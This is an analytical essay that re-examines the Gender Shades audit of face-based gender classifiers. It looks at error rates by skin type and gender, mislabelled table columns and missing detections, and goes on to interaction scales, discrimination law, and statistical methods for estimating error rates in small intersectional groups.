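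IBM and Face++ each mislabelled more than a third of darker-skinned women, about 94 out of 271. This group makes up 21.3% of the benchmark and accounts for between 61% and 72% of each program's errors. The right comparison for a two-way choice is a coin toss, which would be wrong half the time, so an error rate of 34.7% is much closer to guessing than it sounds. (The project's website overshoots here. It describes some results as only a little over 30% correct, when they were about 65% correct.)

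The error gap between the worst-served and best-served groups was 20.8 percentage points for Microsoft, 33.8 for Face++ and 34.4 for IBM. Buolamwini's thesis also reports that darker-skinned women were between 32 and 136 times as likely as lighter-skinned men to be mislabelled. These ratios are too unstable to be useful, because several of the programs in the thesis each mislabelled only one lighter-skinned man, and one more such mistake would have halved the ratio. In the published paper, Microsoft's program mislabelled no lighter-skinned men, which makes its ratio infinite.

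Microsoft's and IBM's products made more errors on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned women, and Face++ did the reverse. The results therefore don't show whether gender or skin type matters more in general.

Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, but the difference was only about two mistakes against three. That difference matters less than how often Face++ answered "male". It gave that label to roughly 69% of darker faces, though only 54% of them belonged to men. A program with that tendency will classify nearly every darker-skinned man correctly but mislabel many darker-skinned women.

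The thesis included a fourth program, a free research classifier trained on the Adience collection of Flickr photographs. It was the least accurate overall, at 77.8%, and its error rates followed a different pattern: 36.8% for darker-skinned women, 31.3% for lighter-skinned women, 27.3% for darker-skinned men and 0.3% for lighter-skinned men. IBM's product was less accurate than the free program in both Senegal (69.4% against 71.1%) and Rwanda (67.1% against 74.7%), although Buolamwini had expected the commercial products to do better everywhere because companies can train on far more pictures.

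### A hiring rule applied to accuracy

American law uses the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for disparate impact, the kind of claim Tommie Moore brought against Hughes Helicopters. A selection practice looks suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. In her thesis, Buolamwini applied the rule to accuracy, comparing the share of each group that a program labels correctly.

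Her column for women against men contains a slip. It divides women's accuracy by the program's overall accuracy instead of by men's, which makes the programs look fairer than they were. Redoing the comparison with the paper's final figures gives this:

| Accuracy ratio | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women to men | 92% | 79% | 84% |
| Darker to lighter | 88% | 88% | 80% |
| Darker-skinned women to lighter-skinned men | 79% | 66% | 65% |

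Microsoft and IBM clear the 80% line on gender and skin type separately, IBM only just, but fall below it for darker-skinned women. The trial judge's rule in *DeGraffenreid* would have allowed this pattern. Microsoft's ratio of 79% is borderline, and it passed at 81% with the thesis's earlier labels. Regulators wrote the 80% rule for hiring decisions, so a gender classifier's ratio carries no legal weight of its own.

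### Two columns with the wrong names

A labelling problem in the paper's main results table changes what the headline numbers appear to mean. The accuracy figures are labelled PPV (positive predictive value, or precision), and the error rate is defined as 100% minus PPV. On that definition, the 21.3% for Face++ on women would be the share of faces labelled "female" that belong to men. A separate column, TPR (true positive rate), should contain recall, the share of women whom the program labels female. That column gives 98.9% for Face++ on women, which would mean that the program misses only 1.1% of them.

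A calculation from the paper's own figures shows that the two names are the wrong way round. Suppose first that the error rates are shares of each group misclassified:

- 21.3% of 567 women is about 121 women labelled male.
- 0.7% of 703 men is about 5 men labelled female.
- Together that is 126 errors among 1,270 people, or 9.9%, close to the reported 10.0%.

Now suppose that the TPR column really contains recall, which is 98.9% for women and 85.1% for men:

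- 1.1% of 567 women is about 6 women labelled male.
- 14.9% of 703 men is about 105 men labelled female.
- Together that is 111 errors, or 8.7%, which does not match.

The first reading also reproduces the other column. If Face++ labels 446 women and 5 men "female", its precision for that label is 446 out of 451, or 98.9%, which is the figure under TPR. IBM's reported total of 12.1% is also closer to the first reading, which gives 12.2%, than to the second, which gives 11.7%. Microsoft's total is 6.2% on both readings, so it doesn't favor either.

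Buolamwini's thesis confirms the mix-up by directly reporting the share of women each program labelled male: 10.5% for Microsoft, 19.6% for IBM and 21.4% for Face++. These figures differ slightly from the paper's, as one would expect after some changes to the labels. The paper's wording also shows the mix-up. It interprets the high "true positive rates" for women as meaning that a "female" label is more likely to be correct than a "male" one, which is a statement about precision.

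The column for false positive rates has a related fault. Its entry for women is always 100% minus the true positive rate listed for men (14.9% and 85.1% for Face++, for example), so it gives the share of "male" labels that went to women. The paper reports that this rate is more than 13 times higher for women than for men, but that figure compares how often the two labels are wrong. By the usual definition of a false positive rate, Face++ labeled 21.3% of women "male" and 0.7% of men "female", a ratio of about 30.

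None of this damages the main finding. The headline error rates are the share of each group that was misclassified, as nearly everyone who quotes them assumes. Unlike precision, they do not depend on how many men and women the benchmark contains. Only readers who take the column headings literally are at risk of being misled.

The paper's 6.0% error rate for Face++ on lighter-skinned women looks wrong. The paper also gives a 4.7% error rate for all lighter-skinned people, which is about 32 errors. Only about three of those errors were on men, so Face++ mislabeled about 29 of the 296 women, or 9.8%. The thesis gives 9.9%. With that correction, the difference in Face++'s error rates between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women shrinks from 28.5 percentage points to about 25.

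The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, announced in *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* that it would release the raw responses, which would let others check these findings. The League no longer provides the portraits, because European data protection law now covers many of them.

### Faces that got no label

A gender classifier first has to find a face, and Buolamwini knew from her own photo that this step can fail. Her thesis gives error rates only for "detected" faces, so the rates exclude portraits in which the software found no face.

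The thesis does not total these missing faces, but its percentages imply how many there were. It says, for instance, that Face++ mislabelled 28.21% of Rwandan women. No whole number of women out of 45 gives that figure, while 11 out of 39 does, so six of the women apparently got no label. The same reasoning for the other groups gives the following counts:

| Portraits with no label | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
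|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda and Senegal (224 portraits) | 21 | 32 | 7 |
| Sweden and Finland (546 portraits) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Nearly all the missing faces in this comparison are African, and most of them are men. Face++ returned no label for about 23 of the 115 men from Rwanda and Senegal, or one in five, so its very low error rate on darker-skinned men does not mean it served them best. The audit's error rates therefore understate how badly Face++ and Microsoft worked for people in those two parliaments. The understatement is larger for men than for women, so adding the missing faces would somewhat narrow the gap between darker-skinned men and women.

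Microsoft's error rate on darker-skinned men rose from 1.7% in the thesis to 6.0% in the paper, or from five men to about 19. The rate for all men also rose, from 0.9% to 2.6%, so new skin type labels can't be the reason. The paper does not explain the increase. Counting some of the missing faces as errors might account for it, but if so, the paper did not do the same for Face++, whose rate stayed at 0.7%.

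### The South African portraits

To test whether better Nordic photography explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were comparable in resolution to the Nordic ones.

| South Africa only | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 154 | 23.8% | 36.0% | 33.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 192 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 5.7% |
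| Lighter-skinned women | 27 | 0.0% | 0.0% (probably about 7%) | 0.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 64 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The check shows persuasively that better Nordic photography cannot have produced the gap among women. On the South African parliament's photographs alone, all three programs still did far worse on darker-skinned women than on anyone else, and Microsoft's and Face++'s error rates for these women were slightly higher than in the full benchmark. All of Microsoft's errors on the South African photographs were on darker-skinned women. The zero error rate reported for Face++ on lighter-skinned women is doubtful, because other figures in the same row imply that it mislabelled two of the 27, but that would still be far below its 36% error rate for darker-skinned women.

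IBM's error rate on darker-skinned men falls from 12.0% in the whole benchmark to 5.7% in the South African subset, and Microsoft's falls from 6.0% to zero. From these figures, IBM must have mislabelled about 22% of the darker-skinned men outside South Africa, nearly all of whom served in the parliaments of Rwanda or Senegal. Buolamwini and Gebru write that the South African trends "closely match" those for the full dataset, which is true of women but only loosely true of men. The less consistent portraits from Rwanda and Senegal may explain many of IBM's errors on darker-skinned men, but the Senegalese members also have the darkest skin in the benchmark on average, so skin type could also be responsible.

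Holding the photography steady also doesn't show what causes the errors on darker-skinned women's portraits. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting oneself as a woman, that were rare in the training pictures. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), a later study of gender classifiers, attributes to them the stronger view that changing only a person's gender and skin color would change a program's performance. It rightly calls this a conjecture, because portraits of different people can't test it. The Gender Shades paper is more cautious, saying that skin may not be fully responsible.

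The thesis contains weak evidence that skin type does not fully explain the errors. Its labels put 15 women from Sweden and Finland in the darker group. Microsoft and Face++ classified the gender of all 15 correctly, and IBM got two wrong. At its usual error rate for darker women, Face++ would have misclassified about five. However, the sample is too small to rely on, and several of the women were probably borderline cases, since the final labels leave only about eight Nordic women in the darker group.

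### Confidence scores and fixed thresholds

IBM's confidence scores, which run from 0 to 1, were close to 1 for lighter-skinned men and women and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. Lower scores where the program makes more mistakes are useful because a customer can have a person check the low-scoring faces.

The scores were still too high to be read as the probability that the label was right. If 0.75 meant a 75% chance of a correct label, a group whose scores lay between 0.75 and 1 would have an error rate below 25%, but IBM's rate for darker-skinned women was 34.7%. Buolamwini and Gebru note that none of the three products gave the probability that a face was female or male. A developer could easily have mistaken IBM's score for such a probability, and would then have trusted the program too much on darker-skinned women, the group it misclassified most often.

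A gender classifier usually assigns a label by comparing a score with a threshold. For example, it might score each face from 0 to 1 for "female" and apply that label at 0.5 or above. A woman who scores 0.4 would be labeled "male". Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would correct her label, but a man who scores 0.38 would then be labeled "female". The threshold sets the balance between these two kinds of error, and the same threshold can produce a very different balance in each group. Buolamwini and Gebru objected that the companies had fixed the threshold for their customers. They wanted vendors to make it adjustable so that users could choose the trade-off and see how it affected each group.

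Among darker faces, Face++ labelled about 94 women male and two men female. A lower threshold for "female" might have corrected many of the women's labels while mislabelling few additional men, but it might not have if the women's scores were far from the threshold. Because Face++ returned no scores, the audit can't show whether the program's scores failed to separate darker-skinned women from men or its threshold was in the wrong place.

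IBM's errors are harder to explain by the choice of threshold. Its classifier labelled about 94 darker-skinned women as male and about 38 darker-skinned men as female, so any change in the threshold that corrected errors on the women would have misclassified more of the men.

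## Whether the combined gap exceeds the sum of the separate gaps

All three programs in Gender Shades did worst on darker-skinned women. This alone doesn't show that they did worse on these women than the separate gaps for skin type and gender would predict. Suppose a program mislabels 1% of lighter-skinned men, 6% of darker-skinned men and 4% of lighter-skinned women. If the two disadvantages add up, it should mislabel 9% of darker-skinned women. The separate gaps would explain that rate, even though it is the highest of the four groups, but they would not explain a rate of 25%.

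A group's combined gap can exceed the sum of its separate gaps by more than another group's does, even when the other group is worse off. *The compounding burden of disability in Mexico* (2026) uses 2020 census records for 10.7 million people to compare the share of each group without social security. Among indigenous women with a disability, 19.8% have none, which is 1.6 percentage points more than the separate penalties for disability, indigenous identity and sex would predict when added together. The share is higher among indigenous men with a disability, at 22.1%, but exceeds the additive prediction by only 0.6 points.

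Crenshaw wrote in 1989 that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", which is close to saying that the combined gap exceeds the sum of the separate gaps. She was not adding percentages, though, and she also recognized double discrimination, in which the two harms simply add up.

### Adding the separate gaps

The part of a combined group's gap that the separate gaps do not predict is the interaction. On the additive scale, the calculation starts from the error rate for lighter-skinned men. Add the skin-type gap among men, then the gender gap among lighter-skinned people. The total is the predicted rate for darker-skinned women, and the interaction is their actual rate minus that prediction. Here it is for the three programs, using the error rates that Buolamwini and Gebru published:

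| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Skin-type gap among men (points) | +6.0 | −0.1 | +11.7 |
| Gender gap among lighter-skinned people (points) | +1.7 | +5.2 | +6.8 |
| **Predicted rate, darker-skinned women** | 7.7% | 5.9% | 18.8% |
| **Actual rate, darker-skinned women** | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| **Interaction (points)** | 13.1 | 28.6 | 15.9 |

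Face++'s other figures imply that its error rate on lighter-skinned women was really about 10%. If so, the error rate predicted for darker-skinned women by adding the separate gaps rises to 9.7%, and the interaction falls to about 25 percentage points, which is still the largest of the three systems. IBM and Face++ each made roughly 94 errors on darker-skinned women. The separate gaps predict about 51 of these errors for IBM but only 16 for Face++, or 26 with the corrected rate.

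The separate gaps have to come from people with only one of the two disadvantages. The overall single-axis gaps, which every audit reports, already include the errors on darker-skinned women. When the four groups are the same size, the two overall gaps always add up to the full gap between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men, whatever the error rates are, so any interaction seems to vanish. For Microsoft, the overall gap is 8.1 points between women and men and 12.2 points between darker- and lighter-skinned people. Adding both to the 0% error rate for lighter-skinned men gives 20.3%, almost exactly the actual 20.8% for darker-skinned women. The same happens for Face++ and IBM.

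Health researchers do the same subtraction but use different terms. *Languishing in the crossroad*, a review of mental health studies, uses terms from Jackson and colleagues. The "joint disparity" is the gap between the doubly disadvantaged and the doubly advantaged, and the "referent disparities" are the two separate gaps. Subtracting the referent disparities from the joint disparity gives the "excess intersectional disparity".

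The combined gap can be smaller than the sum of the separate gaps. *When social identities intersect*, a study of children in India, compares rates of stunting (being too short for one's age) across religion and caste. Compared with Hindu children from forward castes, the risk is 16% higher for children whose only disadvantage is being Muslim and 17% higher for those whose only disadvantage is belonging to a Scheduled Caste, one of the groups at the bottom of the caste order. For children with both disadvantages, the risk is also 17% higher, rather than the 33% expected from adding the two increases.

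In Gender Shades, the interaction looks larger when only the South African portraits are counted. Adding the separate gaps gives a predicted error rate for darker-skinned women of 0% for Microsoft, 0.5% for Face++ (about 8% with the likely correction) and 4.1% for IBM. The actual rates were 23.8%, 36.0% and 33.1%. The programs made few errors on darker-skinned South African men, so the predicted rates are lower than in the full benchmark, while the actual rates for darker-skinned women are almost the same. Uneven photography may therefore have hidden part of the interaction in the full benchmark.

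### Multiplying instead of adding

Many studies compare groups by ratios. IBM mislabelled 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. It mislabelled darker-skinned men 40 times as often and lighter-skinned women about 23.7 times as often. If disadvantages multiply, the predicted error rate for darker-skinned women is 0.3% × 40 × 23.7, or 284%. That rate is impossible, but taken literally it means that darker-skinned women did far better than predicted, so the interaction becomes negative. For Face++ the multiplied prediction is about 5%, close to the additive one. There is no multiplied prediction for Microsoft, because Microsoft's error rate for lighter-skinned men was zero.

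The prediction for IBM exceeds 100% because its classifier made only one error among the lighter-skinned men. With ten errors instead of one, the prediction would have been about 33%, just under the actual rate. Using odds (errors divided by correct labels) instead of error rates, as is common in medicine, keeps the prediction below 100%, but it is still about 78%.

There is a stranger problem. Instead of the ratios of errors, one can multiply the ratios of correct labels, as the four-fifths rule does when applied to accuracy. The same IBM results then give the opposite verdict:

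| Predicted error rate, darker-skinned women | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding gaps | 7.7% | 5.9% | 18.8% |
| Multiplying error ratios | undefined | 5% | 284% |
| Multiplying accuracy ratios | 7.6% | 5.9% | 18.0% |
| *Actual* | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |

Adding doesn't have this weakness, because a gap of 10 points in errors is also a gap of 10 points in accuracy.

Epidemiologists have argued about the choice of scale for decades. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, illustrate the problem with lung cancer data from a 1986 study. The risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. Adding the separate effects predicts a risk of 1.51% for people with both exposures, so the interaction is positive on the additive scale. Multiplying them predicts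 about 5.8%, so the interaction is negative on the multiplicative scale. If both factors affect the outcome, there must be an interaction on at least one of the two scales. Reporting an interaction without naming the scale therefore tells readers little more than that both factors matter.

VanderWeele and Knol favor the additive scale for deciding whom to help. If the risks in the asbestos data are causal, removing asbestos from the homes of 1,000 smokers would prevent about 36 cancers, compared with about six for 1,000 non-smokers. Ranking the groups by ratio would wrongly put non-smokers first, since asbestos multiplies their risk by 6.1 and smokers' risk by only 4.7. IBM's engineers would have made the same mistake if they had used ratios to set priorities. Lowering the error rates for darker-skinned people to those for lighter-skinned people of the same gender would spare 28 of every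 100 darker-skinned women a wrong label, compared with 12 of every 100 darker-skinned men, even though the ratio of darker-skinned to lighter-skinned error rates is 40 among men and only five among women.

An audit meant to count how many people a product fails should therefore use the additive scale. *Intersectional equity in health care*, a Swedish study of who uses health services, also uses absolute differences, because they reflect what the population would gain if the disparity disappeared. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) find that recent work in epidemiology tends to favor the additive scale too. VanderWeele and Knol still recommend reporting both the additive and multiplicative scales, partly because effects on disease may vary less from group to group when expressed as ratios. That argument is about biology and has no obvious counterpart in a gender classifier.

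The scale doesn't matter when a factor has an effect in one group and none in another, which VanderWeele and Knol call a "pure" interaction. For example, some genetic variants seem to raise the risk of lung cancer only in smokers. Microsoft's results on the South African portraits fit this pattern, since every error was on a darker-skinned woman. But that subset included only 91 lighter-skinned people, so the absence of errors in the other groups may be partly due to chance.

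### Proving two grounds or one combination

The same distinction matters in law. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) separate multiple discrimination, in which a non-white woman faces discrimination as a woman and also as a non-white person, from intersectional discrimination, in which she faces it as a non-white woman. They note that European Union law recognizes only multiple discrimination, and they tried to measure how many cases that leaves out.

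Alvarez and Ruggieri took survey records of 21,790 applicants to American law schools and made up an admission rule that uses only college grades and an admission test, with a cutoff that admits 2.3% of them. To test for race discrimination against a given non-white woman, their method finds the 15 non-white applicants whose scores are closest to hers. It then uses a causal model to estimate the scores she would have had if she were white, and finds the 15 white applicants closest to those. If the non-white group has the higher rejection rate, the case counts as potential discrimination. The method repeats the test for sex, and multiple discrimination requires a positive result in both tests. For intersectional discrimination, they treat "non-white woman" as a single attribute and run the test once, comparing non-white women with everyone else.

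Of roughly 1,830 non-white women, eight showed multiple discrimination and 130 intersectional discrimination. With comparison groups of 250 instead of 15, the counts were 40 and 199. The sex test accounts for most of the difference. Among the women identified only by the intersectional test, average rejection rates were almost equal in the sex comparison, at 96% and 94%, but were 93% and 23% in the race comparison.

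So a rule that demands proof on every ground will miss most of these women. But many of them could presumably have won on race alone, and Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that lawyers tend to advise this approach. They expected the two procedures to give different counts, though they would have guessed that multiple discrimination was more common. Their test does not subtract the separate gaps from the combined one, so the counts of 130 and eight are not evidence of an interaction. The results also depend on a causal model of how race and sex affect grades and scores, and nobody can check that model directly.

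Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, make a similar objection to that work and define the terms more strictly. They use multiple discrimination to mean a gender gap and a race gap with no interaction, and intersectional discrimination to mean an interaction with no overall gap for gender or race. The invented company that hired 20% of women, men, Black applicants and white applicants, but no Black women, fits the second definition. They call it compounded discrimination when a gender gap, a race gap and an interaction are all present.

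Kanubala and Valera then generated five artificial sets of 10,000 loan decisions, one for each kind of bias (including bias on gender alone) and one with none, and ran existing measures of combined-group fairness on them. The set with additive bias scored higher than the set with only an interaction. When they strengthened either kind of bias, the scores rose in much the same way.

The second finding is the firmer one, because it follows from what such measures compute. Take two invented programs:

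| Error rate | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 10% | 10% |
| Darker-skinned men | 20% | 10% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 20% | 10% |
| Darker-skinned women | 30% | 30% |
| *Error gap (points)* | 20 | 20 |
| *Interaction (points)* | 0 | 20 |

Anyone who reports only the error gap will describe these two programs the same way, even though the first has two ordinary problems and the second has one that affects only darker-skinned women.

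The finding that the measures respond less to interactions is less certain because it depends on how strong Kanubala and Valera made each bias, and there is no agreed way to make an additive bias and an interaction equally strong. Their interaction-only data also doesn't quite meet their own definition. About half the women in it are Black, so a penalty on Black women alone lowers the average for women and creates an overall gender gap. The near-zero scores on the unbiased set are less reassuring than they look because the researchers rescaled each measure so that its lowest score across the five sets became zero.

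### From an interaction to interlocking systems

A large interaction does not establish its cause. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that works better for people with a certain hair color. A doctor could choose patients by hair color, but dyeing someone's hair would not make the drug work, because hair color is only correlated with a gene that affects the response. Similarly, Microsoft's 13-point interaction shows which people its product failed, but not that skin and gender themselves caused the errors.

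VanderWeele and Knol also give a stricter test. If the rate for people with both factors exceeds the sum of the rates for the two single-factor groups, then some people would have the outcome with both factors but not with either one alone. The error rates of all three programs meet this numerical criterion; for IBM, 34.7% is well above 12.0% plus 7.1%. But the inference holds only if the groups don't differ in anything else that affects the outcome, and portraits of different legislators don't meet that condition.

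A single fault in a gender classifier can also produce an interaction. Suppose a hypothetical program mislabels 10% of lighter-skinned women and 10% of lighter-skinned men, but answers "male" five percentage points more often on darker faces, for both women and men. Errors then rise to 15% for darker-skinned women and fall to 5% for darker-skinned men. The additive prediction for darker-skinned women is 5%, so the interaction is 10 points, although the program has no fault specific to them. Face++ also leans towards "male" on darker faces, which may account for part of its interaction.

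A missing interaction would not refute intersectionality. Double discrimination like that at General Motors can look purely additive in a table. *Understanding unequal ageing*, an article on health inequalities, cites research finding that health gaps between combined groups are typically large and mostly additive. It follows Bauer and Scheim in treating intersectionality as a framework for studying social power, which no single interaction term could falsify. On that view, however, a positive interaction can't give the framework much support, because finding none wouldn't have counted against it.

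Intersectionality theory concerns how institutions distribute power, which error rates don't measure. *Intersectionality in quantitative research* (2021), a systematic review, reports a concern that the idea loses its focus on structural inequality as it spreads between disciplines. Connecting Microsoft's 13-point excess to racism and sexism would require other evidence, such as how the company chose its training photographs.

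## How reliable error rates are for small groups

Microsoft's 13-point interaction is calculated from four error rates, each of which would have been slightly different with a different sample of faces. This chance variation matters more in small groups, and every attribute an evaluator adds makes the groups smaller, since n yes-or-no attributes give 2ⁿ groups. If PPB's 1,270 people were spread evenly, two attributes would give four groups of about 318, five would give 32 groups of about 40, and ten would give 1,024 groups of about one person each.

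Intersectional groups in real data vary widely in size. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) divides the records of 5,000 diabetes patients by four racial categories, four age bands and two genders. Of the 2,689 women, 620 are over 80, and only six of those are Hispanic. Eight of the 32 groups have fewer than ten patients, and nearly half have fewer than 25. Evaluators tend to leave such small groups out or merge them into a category like "other", so an intersectional test misses the people it is supposed to cover.

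### Margins of error in Gender Shades

The standard error measures how far a group's measured error rate typically lies from its true rate, meaning the rate the program would have on an unlimited supply of similar people. For a measured rate p in a group of n people:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

In reasonably large groups, a margin of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured error rate includes the true rate about 95% of the time. Halving the margin requires four times as many people.

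IBM's program mislabelled 34.7% of 271 darker-skinned women. The standard error is √(0.347 × 0.653 / 271), or 2.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 29% to 40%. Buolamwini and Gebru reported no intervals, but the same formula gives them for the other two programs. The standard error of an interaction is the square root of the sum of the four groups' squared standard errors.

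| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| 95% interval | 16% to 26% | 29% to 40% | 29% to 40% |
| Interaction (points) | 13.1 | 24.8 (with the likely correction) | 15.9 |
| 95% interval (points) | 7 to 19 | 18 to 32 | 9 to 23 |

The main finding is secure. IBM made one error on 385 lighter-skinned men, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4%, far below 29%. All three interactions are also clearly above zero. The order of the two worst programs, IBM and Face++, is not meaningful, because the difference between their error rates amounts to less than one misclassified woman.

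The formula doesn't work when a program makes no errors. Microsoft and IBM mislabelled none of the 27 lighter-skinned South African women, so p and the standard error are both zero, as if the rate were known exactly. It is better to work out how high the true rate could be before 27 correct labels became implausible. If the true rate is p, the chance of 27 correct labels is (1 − p)²⁷, which falls to 5% when p is 10.5%. (Dividing 3 by n gives a quick approximation, here 11%.) The reported error rate of 0.0% is therefore compatible with a program that mislabels one lighter-skinned woman in ten.

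The gap in error rates between lighter- and darker-skinned South African women is unlikely to be due to chance, even though there were only 27 lighter-skinned women. Microsoft labelled all 27 correctly. If its true error rate for them were 23.8%, the same as its rate for the darker-skinned women, the chance of that result would be about one in 1,500. Face++ probably made two errors on the 27, which gives an interval of 1% to 24% for its error rate. This is below its interval for the darker-skinned women, 28% to 44%.

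These intervals account only for sampling error, not for wrong skin type labels or uneven photography. Calculating them also means assuming that the legislators were a random sample from a larger population, which they were not.

The n in the formula also has to count people, not recordings or pictures. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed the errors of five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. When they treated every recording as independent, they found an interaction between race and gender. When they first averaged the errors across each speaker's recordings, the separate gaps for race and gender remained but the evidence for an interaction disappeared. They note that 105 speakers are too few to establish an interaction, so the result doesn't rule one out.

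### The largest of many noisy gaps

Suppose a program mislabels exactly 10% of every group, so the true error gap is zero. An auditor who tests 1,270 people in equal groups will still measure a gap, and its average size depends on how finely the auditor divides them:

| Yes-or-no attributes | Groups | People per group | Average error gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 635 | 1.3 points |
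| 2 | 4 | about 318 | 3.5 points |
| 3 | 8 | about 159 | 7 points |
| 5 | 32 | about 40 | 19 points |

Error rates get noisier as groups shrink, and having more groups makes it more likely that one will have an unusually high rate by chance. A program with a 10% error rate will average four errors in a group of 40. Among 32 such groups, the highest count will typically be about eight and the lowest one or zero. The error gap compares these two groups. If the auditor retests the program on new people from the worst group, the error rate will usually fall even though the program hasn't changed.

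Gender Shades found gaps of 21 to 34 points, far larger than the 3.5 or so that chance would produce among four groups. Gaps produced by chance are a much more serious problem in an audit with dozens of groups.

Even without noise, the gap among combined groups would be at least as large as either single-axis gap. The error rate for women, for example, is an average of the rates for the groups of women it combines, so it can't be more extreme than all of them. An audit is therefore almost guaranteed to find a larger gap among combined groups, and the useful findings are how much larger it is and whether chance could explain the difference.

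### Recruiting more people and pooling groups

The most direct remedy is to test more people from rare groups, as PPB did. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the older benchmark IJB-A. At that share, PPB's 1,270 people would have included 56 darker-skinned women, and the interval for IBM's error rate on them would have run from about 22% to 47%. Reaching PPB's actual count of 271 at that share would have taken more than 6,000 portraits.

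Oversampling works only if the people an evaluator can recruit resemble the rest of their group. PPB's narrow confidence interval therefore applies only to women like those in its three African parliaments. Oversampling also changes the benchmark's mix of groups, so the overall accuracy doesn't describe any real population unless the evaluator reweights the results. Each added binary attribute doubles the number of subgroups, so recruiting enough people for every subgroup soon becomes impractical.

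Adding artificial people to a small group in a test set doesn't make the group's measured error rate more reliable. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026), a toolkit for reducing bias in clinical models, includes SMOTE, which creates artificial training examples by interpolating between real members of a rare group. These examples may help a model learn, but in a test set they would add no information beyond the real patients they came from.

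A cheaper remedy is to borrow information from related groups. In its simplest form, called shrinkage, the evaluator pulls each group's measured rate towards the average:

estimate = average + w × (measured rate − average), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the group's standard error and τ is how much the true rates vary from group to group. If the average error rate is 10% and τ is 5 points, a group of 25 people with a measured rate of 30% has a standard error of about 6 points (calculated from the average rate), so w is 0.41 and the estimate is 18%. For a group of 400 with the same measured rate, w is 0.92 and the estimate is 28%.

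Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, used Bayesian models to improve estimates from sparse data. These models combine the data with a prior assumption about likely rates. The researchers tested them on census records and on data from COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, accept that such estimates may be more accurate but prefer confidence intervals for judging whether a system is fair.

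Herlihy and colleagues use a regression that predicts each group's rate from its race, age and gender separately, from a term for each exact combination, and from other facts such as how often its members had been in hospital. A penalty discourages large effects. With no penalty, the regression returns the raw rates, and with a very heavy one it gives every group the same rate. The researchers choose the penalty with which the regression best predicts data they have held back.

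To test this, they treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the full population, repeatedly drew samples of 5,000, and compared the estimates with the true values. The regression and two older shrinkage formulas were about equally accurate, and all three were much more accurate than the raw rates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. The regression's intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. At best, this is equivalent to having roughly 50% more data, which is still too little to make the estimate for a group of six reliable.

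Pooling assumes that related groups resemble one another, which is risky in an intersectional evaluation. In the speech data, the regression pulled the estimates for the two most extreme groups, Black men (the worst served) and white women (the best served), toward the middle. In Gender Shades, adding the separate gaps for gender and skin type predicts an 18.8% error rate for IBM on darker-skinned women, but the actual rate was 34.7%. With 271 women, a pooled estimate would depend mostly on the data, but with ten it could be much nearer the prediction, and the evaluator would miss a harm specific to darker-skinned women.

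### Testing many groups at once

A 95% interval misses the truth one time in 20. With 32 independent groups, the chance that at least one interval misses is 81%. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, construct bounds that hold for all groups together, using a resampling method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw a new test set of the same size from the old one, at random and with replacement, so that some people appear twice and others not at all.
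2. Recalculate every group's rate and note how far it has moved.
3. Keep only the largest movement across all groups, after scaling for group size.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times and set the margin so that 95% of these largest movements fall within it.

Because the margin allows for the worst case among all the groups, the auditor can choose any group on the list after seeing the results. The method assumes that the test cases are independent draws from the target population, and its guarantee is exact only for large samples. In simulations with 100 to 400 test cases, the more practical version of the bounds had 81% to 87% coverage instead of the intended 90%. The basic version gives margins so wide for small groups that Cherian and Candès call them practically unusable. Rescaling narrows these margins but widens those for the largest groups.

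They accept a weaker guarantee for flagging a group as unfairly treated, since a wrong flag does less harm than a false certificate of fairness. They limit the false discovery rate, the average share of flags that are wrong. With a limit of 10%, they checked COMPAS scores for 6,781 defendants across several dozen combinations of race, sex and age, looking for groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above average. A false positive is a defendant scored as high-risk who did not reoffend within two years. Earlier work had found a high rate among Black defendants. They traced it mainly to younger Black defendants, and also flagged nearly every other group under 25. A group without a flag may still have a high false positive rate, because it may be too small for the test to detect one.

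*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares the share of favorable decisions in a group with the share among everyone else. If both sides have at least 30 favorable and 30 unfavorable decisions, it uses the standard formula. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. Applied to the 27 lighter-skinned South African women, that calculation gives an upper limit of 10.1%, close to the 10.5% above.

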